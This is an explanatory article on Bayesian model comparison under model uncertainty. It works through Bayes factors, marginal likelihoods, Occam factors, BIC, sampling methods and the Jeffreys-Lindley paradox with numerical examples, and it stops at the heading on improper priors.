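# Reasoning under model uncertainty: Bayesian model selection and rational decisions when several models fit the data

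## What does it mean to be uncertain about which model produced the data?

In statistics, Bayesian model comparison assigns probabilities to rival explanations of the same data. Each explanation is a *model*, a rule that gives a probability to every possible data set and usually has some adjustable numbers. Several models can fit the same observations and still disagree about what comes next. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) gives the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" reproduces it, and so does a cubic formula with fractional coefficients. "Add 4" continues with 15 and 19, while the cubic continues with −19.9 and 1043.8. Anyone betting on the fifth number has to decide how far to trust each rule.

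The Bayesian way of deciding is part of Bayesian decision theory, which Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, describes as a mathematical model of reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. *Formal Representations of Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ranks this theory well ahead of its competitors as an account of practical rationality.

### Degrees of belief

In Bayesian theory, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Frequentist statistics, the main alternative, defines probability as a long-run frequency. A fair coin has probability 0.5 of heads because about half of a great many tosses land heads. The statement "this coin is fair" is either true or false and has no long-run frequency, so frequentists test such statements without giving them probabilities. Assigning a probability to a model being right therefore assumes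 the Bayesian meaning of probability.

The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the rules of probability concerns bets. Suppose someone believes in heads to degree 0.6 and in tails to degree 0.6, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the named side comes up. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20 and pay back exactly $1 however the coin lands. Degrees of belief that sum to 1 rule out this particular loss. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the argument constrains beliefs only at one moment, and by itself does not require anyone to revise them in the Bayesian way when data arrive. Establishing that requirement takes further assumptions, which some philosophers reject.

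A coin is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary. Take the model "tosses are independent, and each lands heads with the same probability θ". Here θ is a *parameter*, a number that the model leaves open. The *prior* is the spread of belief over θ before any toss, and a uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 alike. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed tosses for a given θ: for seven heads and three tails in a particular order it is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the spread of belief after seeing the data D:

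P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) × P(θ) / P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". With a uniform prior and seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior peaks at θ = 0.7. The probability of heads on the next toss, averaged over the posterior, is 8/12, or about 0.67, because the prior shifts it slightly towards 0.5. With only one model, the divisor P(D) just makes the posterior sum to 1. With several models, we also use each model's P(D), called its marginal likelihood, to compare them.

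### Outcomes, parameters and models

Even a person who knows that θ, the coin's probability of heads, is exactly 0.5 cannot tell how the next toss will land. That is uncertainty about an outcome within a model. Usually the person does not know θ either, which adds uncertainty about a parameter. The model itself may also be wrong. For example, each toss may tend to repeat the last one because whoever tosses the coin always picks it up the same way. No value of θ can express that tendency, because the model assumes that the tosses are independent.

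*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) describes uncertainty about the model, its parameters and the data in a single scheme, taken from the statistician David Draper. In this scheme, one draws a model from the prior over models, then a parameter value from that model's own prior, then the data. Bayes' rule uses the observed data to infer the model and parameter value. More data reduce only some of the uncertainty. A thousand tosses give a close estimate of θ and do much to distinguish independent tosses from sticky ones, but the next toss of a fair coin is still as uncertain as the first.

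Error bars from a single model cover less uncertainty than they seem to. Yao (2019) stresses in *Bayesian Aggregation* that a posterior for a parameter always presupposes the model, so it can be very narrow even when the model is false.

The distinction between models and parameters depends partly on how a statistician sets up the problem. A single larger model could include a "stickiness" parameter, where zero means independent tosses, and the question of which model is right would become a question about that parameter's value. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) would ideally build a larger model every time, but *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* works with lists of separate models because a larger one can take a lot of thought and computation to build.

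### The machine example

A machine has run ten times without failure. Under Model A, each run fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Under Model B, the runs are independent and share one failure probability, which is fixed but unknown and has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Each model has prior probability 1/2. The owner can run the machine once more, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing L if it fails, or leave it off and get 0.

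Ten runs without a failure fit both models. They are likely under model A, and model B's range includes failure probabilities low enough to produce them nearly every time. Before any runs, however, the chance that the first would fail was 0.01 under model A and 1/2 under model B, averaged over its prior. Model B's range includes 0.01, but its prior is spread so evenly that no single value has nonzero probability.

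MacKay separates *inference*, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses, from *decision theory*, which uses those probabilities to choose among actions. Working out how strongly the ten runs should favour one model is inference, while choosing whether to start the machine again is a decision. In his account, comparing models does not commit anyone to picking one of them.

Getting from belief to action takes a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is to the person deciding. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, build a decision problem from the available actions, the unknown state of the world, a utility for each action in each state, and the current beliefs about that state. The best action is the one with the highest *expected utility*, the average of its utilities weighted by their probabilities. If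 the owner gives failure the probability p, then

expected utility of running = (1 − p) − pL

and running beats stopping exactly when p is below 1/(1 + L). For L = 9 the threshold is 10%. For L = 999 it is one in a thousand, so an owner with p = 0.05 should run the machine in the cheap case and leave it off in the expensive one. The hard part is what to use for p when the two models give different answers.

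### Scoring a forecast

Stating a probability is also an action, and we can assign it a utility. The usual choice is the *log score*, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.6 scores ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 if the coin lands heads and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92 if it lands tails. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

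Statisticians call the log score *proper* because forecasters who want the best expected score should report exactly what they believe. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the score were the probability assigned to the actual outcome, without the logarithm. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 would then expect a score of 0.52 from reporting that belief, but 0.6 from claiming certainty. The log score is also *local*, meaning that it doesn't depend on how probability was divided among the outcomes that did not happen. With more than two possible outcomes, and under mild conditions, it is the only score that is both proper and local, apart from rescaled versions of itself. Vehtari and Ojanen credit José-Miguel Bernardo with that result.

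The *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the expected loss in log score from predicting with one distribution p when another distribution q is true:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [ q(y) / p(y) ]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes y. For a fair coin and a forecast of 0.6 for heads, it comes to

0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.020 nats per toss,

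where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. That looks negligible, but it adds up. Over a thousand tosses the expected gap is about 20.4 nats, which corresponds to the fair forecast giving the whole sequence some 700 million times the probability that the 0.6 forecast gave it (luck moves that factor a great deal from one sequence to another). The measure is also lopsided. Forecasting 0.99 for a fair coin costs 1.61 nats per toss, while forecasting 0.5 for a coin that lands heads 99% of the time costs only 0.64.

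None of this involves L. A forecasting error of 0.020 nats might be harmless to one machine's owner and ruinous to another's. Vehtari and Ojanen therefore prefer a utility designed for the application, and treat the log score as a standard choice when nobody can state the costs.

### Is the true model on the list?

The KL divergence refers to a true distribution, and a prior of 1/2 on each of two models seems to imply that one of them is true. In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José-Miguel Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified problems by how the list of candidate models, M, relates to the process that produced the data. In an *M-closed* problem, the true process is one of the candidates, but nobody knows which. In an *M-complete* (or M-completed) problem, the analyst has a fuller account of the process that is not on the list, but uses the candidates because that account is too hard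 to compute with or explain. In an *M-open* problem, the true process is not on the list and nobody can write it down, because they lack the time, knowledge or computing power.

The machine could fall under any of these. If a programmer flipped a coin to choose between models A and B and then simulated ten runs, the problem is M-closed. If an engineer has a detailed simulation of wear and uses A and B as simpler summaries for a manager, the problem is M-complete. If the data come from a real machine, with dust in the bearings and an erratic maintenance schedule that nobody has modelled, the problem is M-open. Yao sees little reason to think any model captures the truth, except in rare cases such as computer simulations, and this seems right for most data people care about.

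Statisticians disagree about what "the true process" means in the M-open case. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, read Bernardo and Smith as saying that a true model exists but nobody can specify it. They prefer a stricter definition, under which nobody can even conceive of a true model, because it keeps the M-open and M-complete classes from overlapping. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) takes the subjectivist view that the data-generating process represents what the decision maker would believe after unlimited reflection on all the available information. On this view, a working model approximates those ideal beliefs, and the M-open problem arises because human reflection is limited.

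The dispute matters most for what a model's probability can mean. Gutiérrez-Peña (2022), in *Model selection as point estimation*, restates Bernardo and Smith's view that assigning probabilities to the candidates makes sense only in the M-closed case. If the owner is sure that both A and B are false, a degree of belief of 1/2 in each is a mistake. Steel (2017), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, acknowledges the tension but, like most of the literature, assumes that users are comfortable with such priors.

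Model probabilities can be interpreted without assuming that any of the models is true. Le and Clarke treat the weights as a kind of pseudo-belief, the weight someone would give each model before seeing data, as a device for making predictions. Mattei reads a model's posterior probability as the probability that it is the most useful one in the family, and points out that engineers and scientists still rely on Newtonian mechanics even though they know it is false. The calculations stay the same under this reading, but usefulness has to be measured by some standard, such as the log score on future data. The most useful model can still be a poor one, and Mattei warns that a posterior probability near 1 may show only that a model is less useless than its rivals. Statisticians call a list of models *misspecified* when it leaves out the true process, and Bayesian weights can then go wrong in ways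 that more data do not fix.

### Origins

The prior in the machine example puts half its weight on a single value, 0.01, and spreads the other half over an interval. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015) traces the idea of giving a general law its own share of prior probability to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. It also reports that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior of this mixed shape in 1932. Jeffreys developed the method in *Theory of Probability* (1939), and according to Mattei he later called it his most important contribution to probability and statistics. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave the theory its best-known foundation for decisions by deriving both probabilities and utilities from conditions on a person's preferences. Mattei dates the method's wide popularity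 to the 1990s, when MacKay's 1991 thesis introduced it to machine learning and a 1995 review by Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery introduced it to the rest of science. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025), a study of networks that carry a probability distribution over their internal weights, still sorts problems into M-closed, M-complete and M-open and uses the log score to judge predictions.

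## How does probability theory weigh models that fit the data equally well?

After ten runs without a failure, the machine's owner has to compare models A and B. Bayes' rule applies to whole models just as it does to parameters, and dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes their common divisor:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the *Bayes factor*, which is the ratio of the probabilities the two models gave the data. In *Bayes Factors*, Kass and Raftery (1995) trace the name to I. J. Good, who credited the method to Alan Turing as well as to Jeffreys.

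A Bayes factor can show support for a hypothesis of "no difference", which an ordinary significance test cannot. Kass and Raftery give the example of molecular biologists whose theory predicted equal mutation rates in two lines of bacteria. A chi-squared test did not reject equal rates, but it did not measure how strongly the data supported that hypothesis.

### The marginal likelihood

Model A has no adjustable parameter, so the probability it gave to ten successes is simply 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. Model B leaves the failure probability p open, and each value of p gives the data a different probability. The *marginal likelihood* (or evidence) averages them over the prior:

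P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

Model B's marginal likelihood is the integral of (1 − p)¹⁰ from 0 to 1, which is 1/11 ≈ 0.091. The Bayes factor is 0.904/0.091, or about 9.9 in favour of A. With even prior odds, the posterior probabilities are 0.909 for A and 0.091 for B. (These are close to the marginal likelihoods only because the marginal likelihoods happen to add up to nearly 1.) An owner who had given A a prior probability of 1/10 would end up with a posterior probability of 0.52 for A.

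Other results would have changed the odds a great deal:

| Failures in ten runs | Probability under A | Probability under B | Posterior probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.501 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.00011 | 0.091 | 0.001 |

The column for B is constant because a uniform prior makes every count from zero to ten equally likely. *A Tutorial on Bridge Sampling* (Gronau, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2017) derives this result for any number of trials.

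### A record of predictions

The marginal likelihood is also the product of a model's forecasts, each made one step ahead. By the rules of probability,

P(y₁, …, yₙ | M) = P(y₁ | M) × P(y₂ | y₁, M) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, M)

Model A gives every success a probability of 0.99. Model B's probability rises after each success, from 1/2 for the first to 2/3 for the second, 3/4 for the third and 10/11 for the tenth. Most terms cancel when these ten fractions are multiplied, so the product is again 1/11. The first three runs account for more than half of A's advantage on the logarithmic scale, because B's forecasts were poorest then.

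If the successes continued, the Bayes factor in favour of A would peak at about 37 after roughly a hundred runs. From then on, B's predicted probability of success would be above 0.99, so each further success would slightly favour B. After 644 runs without a failure, B would have the higher marginal likelihood. A failure on the eleventh run would instead cut the Bayes factor from 9.9 to 1.2.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log scores, so the log of the Bayes factor is the difference between two forecasters' total scores. Kass and Raftery point out that this interpretation does not require either model to be true. It does require the forecasts to start from the prior. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* contrasts the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each data point after fitting it to all the others. Cross-validation measures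 only how well the model predicts the last point, averaged over reorderings of the data, while the marginal likelihood also counts the early forecasts, made with little or no data.

### Why flexible models are at a disadvantage

The probabilities that a model gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1. A model that can accommodate many data sets must divide its probability among them, so it usually gives less to any one of them. A more restrictive model puts more probability on fewer data sets, so it is favored over the flexible model if one of those occurs. MacKay points out that this produces a preference for simpler models even when the prior treats simple and complex models alike.

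His sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 shows how large the effect can be. The first model is "add n". Suppose that n and the first number could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, which makes 101 possibilities. Only n = 4 with a first number of −1 produces the sequence, so

P(D | add n) = 1/101 × 1/101 ≈ 0.0001

The second model computes each number from the previous one, x, as cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. Let each numerator run from −50 to 50 and each denominator from 1 to 50. The sequence requires c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11. There are four ways to write c within these limits (−1/11, −2/22, −3/33 and −4/44), four ways to write d, and two to write e. That gives

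P(D | cubic) = 1/101 × 4/5050 × 4/5050 × 2/5050 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹²

The Bayes factor favors "add n" by about forty million to one, although both rules fit the four numbers perfectly. This figure depends on the assumed ranges, and the next section covers how much such choices matter.

The marginal likelihood penalises the spread of a model's predictions, not the complexity of its formula. A third model could fix the cubic rule's coefficients at exactly those three values and leave only the first number open. Its marginal likelihood would be 1/101, which is 101 times that of "add n". Hardly anyone would believe this model, because before seeing the data nobody had grounds to single out that cubic among the vast number of others, so its prior probability is low. Any distrust of strange formulas has to enter through the prior over models.

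MacKay applies the same reasoning to coincidences. In one picture, a tree trunk hides the middle of what could be one box or two. If there are two, they would have to match by chance in height (1 chance in 20) and colour (1 in 16), and each would have to have an edge hidden by the trunk or the other box (about 1 in 2 for each). Multiplying these probabilities gives odds of roughly a thousand to one in favour of a single box.

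### The Occam factor

For a model with one continuous parameter, a picture of the integral explains the penalty. Suppose the prior is uniform over a range of width W, so its density is 1/W. The likelihood has a single peak, and only values within a narrower width w around it fit the data well. The integral is roughly the height of the peak times its width, times the prior density:

P(D | M) ≈ best fit × (w / W)

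The ratio w/W is the *Occam factor*, the share of the prior range that remains plausible given the data. It is small if the prior allowed a wide range of values and the data have ruled out most of them.

The Laplace approximation, named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, makes the width precise. It replaces the peak by a bell curve of the same height and curvature, whose area is known exactly. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, the width w is √(2π) × s. With d parameters the formula becomes

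P(D | M) ≈ P(D | θ̂, M) × P(θ̂ | M) × (2π)^(d/2) / √det A

where θ̂ is the most probable parameter value and A is a matrix that measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards around it. Everything after the first term is the Occam factor.

We can check this approximation on the coin from the first section, which gave seven heads and three tails. The likelihood peaks at θ = 0.7 with a value of 0.00222. The bell curve around that peak has s ≈ 0.145 and therefore a width of 0.363, which gives an approximate marginal likelihood of 0.00081. The exact value is 1/1320, or 0.00076. A fair coin gives the same sequence a probability of 0.00098. So the fair-coin model has the higher marginal likelihood, by a factor of 1.3, even though θ = 0.7 fits the tosses 2.3 times as well as θ = 0.5.

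The approximation needs enough data and a posterior with one main peak that is roughly bell-shaped and away from the edges of the parameter range. From experience, Kass and Raftery worry about samples with fewer than 5 observations per parameter and expect the approximation to work well in most familiar problems when there are more than 20 per parameter. In well-behaved cases, its relative error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

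An exact version of the Occam factor also exists. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, rearrange Bayes' rule to get

ln P(D | M) = ln P(D | θ̂, M) − ln [ posterior density at θ̂ / prior density at θ̂ ]

They call the last term the model's *flexibility*. It depends on both the prior and the number of parameters, so a model with many parameters can still be inflexible if its prior confines them tightly.

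Model B illustrates the exact version. Its best-fitting value is p = 0, which gives ten successes a probability of 1. At that point the posterior density is 11 and the prior density is 1, so the Occam factor is 1/11. Model A fits worse, giving the same data a probability of 0.904, but it has no parameter and therefore no penalty. The Laplace approximation fails for model B because the peak is at the edge of the range, where the posterior looks nothing like a bell curve. It gives 0.79 instead of the correct 0.091.

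### BIC

As data accumulate, the likelihood becomes more sharply peaked. In a regular model the curvature grows in proportion to n, so the posterior's width shrinks like 1/√n in each of the d directions, and the Occam factor shrinks like n^(−d/2). Keeping only the terms that grow with n leaves

ln P(D | M) ≈ ln P(D | θ̂, M) − (d/2) ln n

Gideon Schwarz published this approximation in 1978. Multiplying it by −2 gives the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), for which lower values are better. The BIC is popular because researchers can compute it from just the best fit, the number of parameters and the sample size, without specifying a prior.

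Kass and Raftery note that a Bayes factor computed from BIC generally stays wrong by some constant factor, however large the sample. They still find it a reasonable guide in large samples, because the log of the Bayes factor is then usually large compared with the error. They also describe a prior that carries as much information as a single observation, for which BIC is much more accurate.

Rougier and Priebe are more sceptical and recommend estimating the marginal likelihood directly. Since ln n is only about 2.3 times the number of digits in n, the ln n term may need an enormous sample to outweigh everything that BIC leaves out. The two running examples show why both opinions are reasonable. For the coin, BIC gives 0.00070, which is only 7% too low. For model B it gives 0.32, which would reduce the Bayes factor in favour of A from 9.9 to 2.9.

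BIC also requires care about what to count. In a survival study, for example, n can be the number of deaths rather than patients, because patients who are still alive contribute less information. According to *Bayes Factor Consistency* (Chib and Kuffner, 2016), BIC does not reliably find the best model when neither candidate is a special case of the other. In neural networks, many different parameter settings can produce the same predictions, so counting parameters gives the wrong penalty, and a quantity called the learning coefficient replaces d/2.

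### Computing marginal likelihoods

Few models have an integral as easy to compute as model B's. The most obvious numerical method is to draw parameter values from the prior and average their likelihoods. Gronau and colleagues apply it to an example in which a person answers two of ten true-or-false questions correctly, with a uniform prior on the chance of a correct answer. Twelve random draws give an estimate of 0.0945, close to the exact value of 1/11 (about 0.0909).

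Averaging the likelihood over draws from the prior stops working when a model has many parameters. Suppose a model has 20 parameters and the data narrow each one to a tenth of its prior range. Only one prior draw in 10²⁰ lands in the region the data support, so the average depends on the few draws that happen to land there, or misses the region entirely. Models of this size are common. Gronau and colleagues describe a psychological model with four parameters per person. For 30 people, it has 128 parameters, including those for the group.

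*Bridge sampling* estimates the marginal likelihood from two sets of draws. One set comes from the posterior, which standard simulation methods can sample without knowing the marginal likelihood. The other comes from a distribution that resembles the posterior and has a known formula. The estimate is a ratio of two averages, one over each set, with weights that emphasise the region where the two distributions overlap. The best weights depend on the marginal likelihood, so the program starts from a guess and updates it until the estimate stops changing. *bridgesampling* (2017) provides the method as a package for the statistical language R. Gronau and colleagues found the method accurate on a model of how people learn in a gambling task, both for one person and for a group.

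*Nested sampling*, which is especially popular in cosmology and astronomy, turns the many-dimensional integral into a one-dimensional one. It orders parameter values by their likelihood and asks how much of the prior lies above each level. In practice, the algorithm

1. draws N points from the prior;
2. removes the point with the lowest likelihood and records that likelihood;
3. replaces it with a new draw from the prior that has a higher likelihood;
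4. repeats, shrinking the remaining share of the prior by a factor of about e^(−1/N) each time.

The marginal likelihood is approximately the sum of the recorded likelihoods, each multiplied by the share of the prior removed at that step. Step 3 is the difficult one. Martino and Llorente (2026) argue in *Nested Sampling* that drawing from the prior above a given likelihood can be even harder than drawing from the posterior. They say sophisticated implementations have largely solved the problem in practice, though the theory still relies on several approximations.

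### What more data do

In an M-closed problem, enough data will normally reveal the true model. Joseph Doob proved the basic result in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. Suppose different parameter values always imply different distributions for the data, the true value is drawn from the prior, and the observations are independent draws given that value. Then, with probability 1, the posterior concentrates around the true value as observations accumulate.

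Because the theorem holds only "with probability 1", the posterior may fail to converge for some set of true values to which the prior gives probability zero, and the theorem does not identify which values these are. Miller considers this a small concern for ordinary models with a sensible prior, but a real one for models with infinitely many parameters, where the exceptional set can be very large.

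The theorem covers the machine if the owner treats the two models as one, with a single failure probability p and a prior that mixes theirs. Model A's value, p = 0.01, has positive prior probability, so it cannot be an exception to the theorem. If A is true, its posterior probability will therefore approach 1 with probability 1. If p is drawn from model B's uniform prior, B's posterior probability will also approach 1 with probability 1. The obvious exception for B is p = 0.01, where the two models describe the same machine.

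How fast the odds come to favour the true model depends on the KL divergence. Suppose one model gives the true distribution q, its rival gives p, and neither has free parameters. Each observation y adds ln[q(y)/p(y)] to the log odds in favour of the true model. The average of this term under q is, by definition, KL(q ‖ p), so the log odds grow by that amount per observation on average. For a fair coin and a rival forecast of 0.6, the divergence is 0.020 nats per toss. If the odds start even, the expected log odds reach ln 100, equivalent to odds of 100 to 1, after about 226 tosses. *A Short Note on Almost Sure Convergence of Bayes Factors* (2017) shows that Bayes factors also grow exponentially in much more general settings, as long as some KL divergence keeps separating the models.

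Models A and B do not always satisfy that condition. If the true failure probability is 0.05, A's forecasts lose 0.041 nats per run, and a thousand runs with 50 failures favour B by about 10¹⁶ to 1. If A is true, B's posterior for p concentrates near 0.01, and B's forecasts become almost as good as A's. The evidence for A then grows only because B's Occam factor shrinks like 1/√n. A thousand runs with ten failures, the rate A predicts, favour A by only about 126 to 1, and ten thousand runs with a hundred failures favour it by about 400 to 1.

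*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) gives these as the usual rates when one model fixes a parameter at a single value and the other has a prior density that is positive at that value. *The Whetstone and the Alum Block* (2013) calls the slow rate a serious deficiency and recommends priors for the larger model that fall to zero at the value fixed by the smaller one. These priors speed up learning when the smaller model is true, but they also change what the larger model means, since values close to 0.01 are no longer plausible under it.

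Doob's theorem also assumes that the list of models stays fixed while data accumulate. Chib and Kuffner report a result by Valen Johnson and David Rossell for regressions in which the number of candidate predictors grows like the square root of the sample size. Under common priors, the posterior probability of the true model then tends to zero. The true model can still be more probable than each rival, but the rivals become so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability.

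### Putting Bayes factors into words

Scientists often translate Bayes factors into verbal grades of evidence. In Kass and Raftery's condensed version of Jeffreys' scale, a Bayes factor from 3.2 to 10 is "substantial" evidence, 10 to 100 is "strong" and above 100 is "decisive". On their own scale, 3 to 20 is "positive", 20 to 150 is "strong" and above 150 is "very strong". Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists another version, by Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, in which 3 to 10 is "moderate" and 10 to 30 is "strong".

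The machine's Bayes factor of 9.9 is therefore substantial, positive or moderate evidence for model A, depending on the scale. One more successful run would raise it to 10.7, which is strong evidence on two of these scales but still positive on the third.

The cut-offs partly reflect convenience. *Approximate Bayes factors* (1996) prefers a scale with wider categories because reasonable changes to the prior then rarely move a Bayes factor across more than one boundary, while on Jeffreys' original scale they often move it across two. Kass and Raftery describe the grades as a rough statement about standards of evidence in science, and accept that other fields need different ones. They cite a proposal by the forensic statistician Ian Evett that forensic evidence alone should settle a criminal trial only if the posterior odds of guilt are at least 1,000 to 1. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, reaching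 those odds would take a Bayes factor of a million.

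## How far does the answer depend on the priors?

Model B treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Suppose the owner learns that machines of this make never fail more than one run in five, and narrows the range to 0 to 0.2. The prior density is now 5 instead of 1, and the marginal likelihood of ten successes becomes

5 × (1 − 0.8¹¹)/11 ≈ 0.416

instead of 0.091. With even prior odds, B's posterior probability rises from 0.091 to 0.315, and the Bayes factor in favour of A falls from 9.9 to 2.2. A range of 0 to 0.02 would bring it down to 1.0.

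Estimates within model B change much less. Its expected failure probability after ten successes falls from 0.083 to 0.066 when the upper limit drops to 0.2. After a hundred successes, the wide and narrow versions give expected failure probabilities that differ by less than one part in a hundred million. The narrow version's marginal likelihood is still five times as high, and further successes will not close that gap. The prior density multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the posterior for the failure probability, so it cancels. The marginal likelihood is the denominator alone, so the prior density still affects it.

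Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, regard the prior as an integral part of the model, so a different prior should give a different answer. The machine example supports this view, because the two versions of B make different predictions. Before the first run, the wide version gives failure a probability of 1/2 and the narrow version gives it 1/10. But the owner may have no good reason to choose 0.2 over 0.3.

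### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

Suppose a scientist takes n measurements of an effect θ, each with noise of standard deviation 1. The null hypothesis is that θ is exactly zero. Under the alternative, θ has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ. If the sample mean lies z standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is

√(1 + nτ²) × exp[ −(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²) ]

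as Lovric (2025) sets out in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*. For a result two standard errors from zero, this gives:

| Measurements | Sample mean | Bayes factor for no effect, τ = 1 | Bayes factor for no effect, τ = 0.1 | Standard errors at which the evidence balances, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 135 | 13.5 | 3.7 |

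The *p-value* is the chance of a result at least this far from zero if there is no effect. It is 0.046 in every row, so each result counts against the null hypothesis at the usual 5% threshold. With a large enough sample, a frequentist can therefore reject the null while a Bayesian is nearly certain that it is true. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, reports that with z = 1.96 and even prior odds, the null reaches a posterior probability of 95% at n = 16,818.

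Dennis Lindley made the conflict famous in 1957, but Wagenmakers and Ly (2021) show in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* that Harold Jeffreys had derived it by 1935 and built his tests around it. Jeffreys explained it by comparing how large a coincidence each hypothesis requires. With a million measurements, the null requires a deviation that chance produces in about 1 in 22 experiments. The alternative requires an effect no larger than 0.002, which has a probability of 1 in 630 under the prior with τ = 1, so the null requires the smaller coincidence.

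Lindley concluded that a fixed significance level means different things in samples of different sizes. An example from I. J. Good, adapted by Wagenmakers and Ly, tests this without any prior over a continuous effect. A bag holds ten balls, and the null hypothesis is that five are white. Drawing with replacement could give 120 white balls in 200 draws, 429 in 780, or 9,690 in 19,000. The p-value is about 0.006 in each case. The closest alternative hypothesis with more white balls is that six are white. The first result favours six over five by 56 to 1, but the second is almost neutral, and the third favours five by about 10¹³⁵ to 1. Lindley's criticism of the p-value as a measure of evidence seems right.

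With a continuous effect, however, some rival value always lies close to the data, and the prior determines how much weight it gets. Maurice Bartlett pointed out in 1957 that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, and that including it makes the size of the Bayes factor much more arbitrary. The formula depends on n and τ only through nτ², so a prior ten times as wide has the same effect as a hundred times as many measurements. The figure of 135 is only as credible as the assumption that effects near 1 were plausible. A scientist who expected effects of around 0.01 would get a Bayes factor of 1.4 from the same million measurements.

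Bartlett suggested shrinking the prior as the sample grows, because researchers who expect small effects plan large studies. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) also removes the dependence on n, using priors that express indifference to sample size. Wagenmakers and Ly object that under Bartlett's scaling the null could never gain convincing support. If nτ² stays at 100, for example, even a sample mean of zero gives a Bayes factor of only 10 in favor of the null, whether n is a hundred or a million. They add that people collect large samples for other reasons too, such as when data are cheap or the topic is important.

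Lovric finds that changing the prior's width can reverse the direction of the evidence. With z = 2 and n = 50, a prior with τ = 0.8 gives a Bayes factor of 0.83, slightly in favour of an effect, while τ = 1.5 gives 1.47, slightly against one. He proves that every result more than one standard error from zero has a flip point, a width at which the evidence changes direction. The reversal in this example is minor because both Bayes factors are close enough to 1 to fall in the lowest grade of the usual verbal scales. At z = 2, the evidence for an effect is weak whatever the width, since no normal prior centred on zero can favour an effect by more than 2.2 to 1. At z = 3 and n = 100, the flip point is τ = 9, a prior width nine times the noise in a single measurement.

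Frequentists can reasonably reply that nothing in the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson obliges anyone to keep the 5% level as samples grow, and Pearson himself called lowering it "quite legitimate". In the last column of the table, the p-value at which the evidence balances (a Bayes factor of 1) falls from 0.03 at a hundred measurements to 0.0002 at a million. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) describes the Bayesian test as a likelihood-ratio test whose error rate shrinks with n. Robert adds that a z of 2 rarely persists as data accumulate. If the true effect were 0.02, a million measurements would put z near 20, and both methods would detect it.

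The econometrician Aris Spanos gives another frequentist reply. After a test rejects the null, he asks how large an effect the data warrant. With a 90% standard, the data in the last row of the table warrant only the claim that θ exceeds about 0.0007. Robert objects that the user must choose the 90% and then judge whether 0.0007 matters. That is true, but someone using a Bayes factor must also judge whether 0.0007 matters.

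Some statisticians reject the question because they think no effect is ever exactly zero. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, quotes Joseph Kadane, who had looked for about 15 years for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe and found one, in a test of an astrologer. Physicists, however, take seriously the possibility that the photon has exactly zero mass. Cousins shows that the paradox arises whenever the null's range is much narrower than the measurement error and the measurement error is much narrower than the alternative's range, so the null need not be a single point.

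If the scientist instead asks whether θ lies within 0.01 of zero, the same prior can be used for both answers, as *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) points out. A million measurements with a mean of 0.002 then show that the effect is almost certainly smaller than 0.01 and probably positive. Consistent with this, *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) describes the paradox as a conflict between statistical and practical significance. The interval seems the better choice for most applied questions, but a point null is appropriate when theory singles out a value.

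### Improper priors

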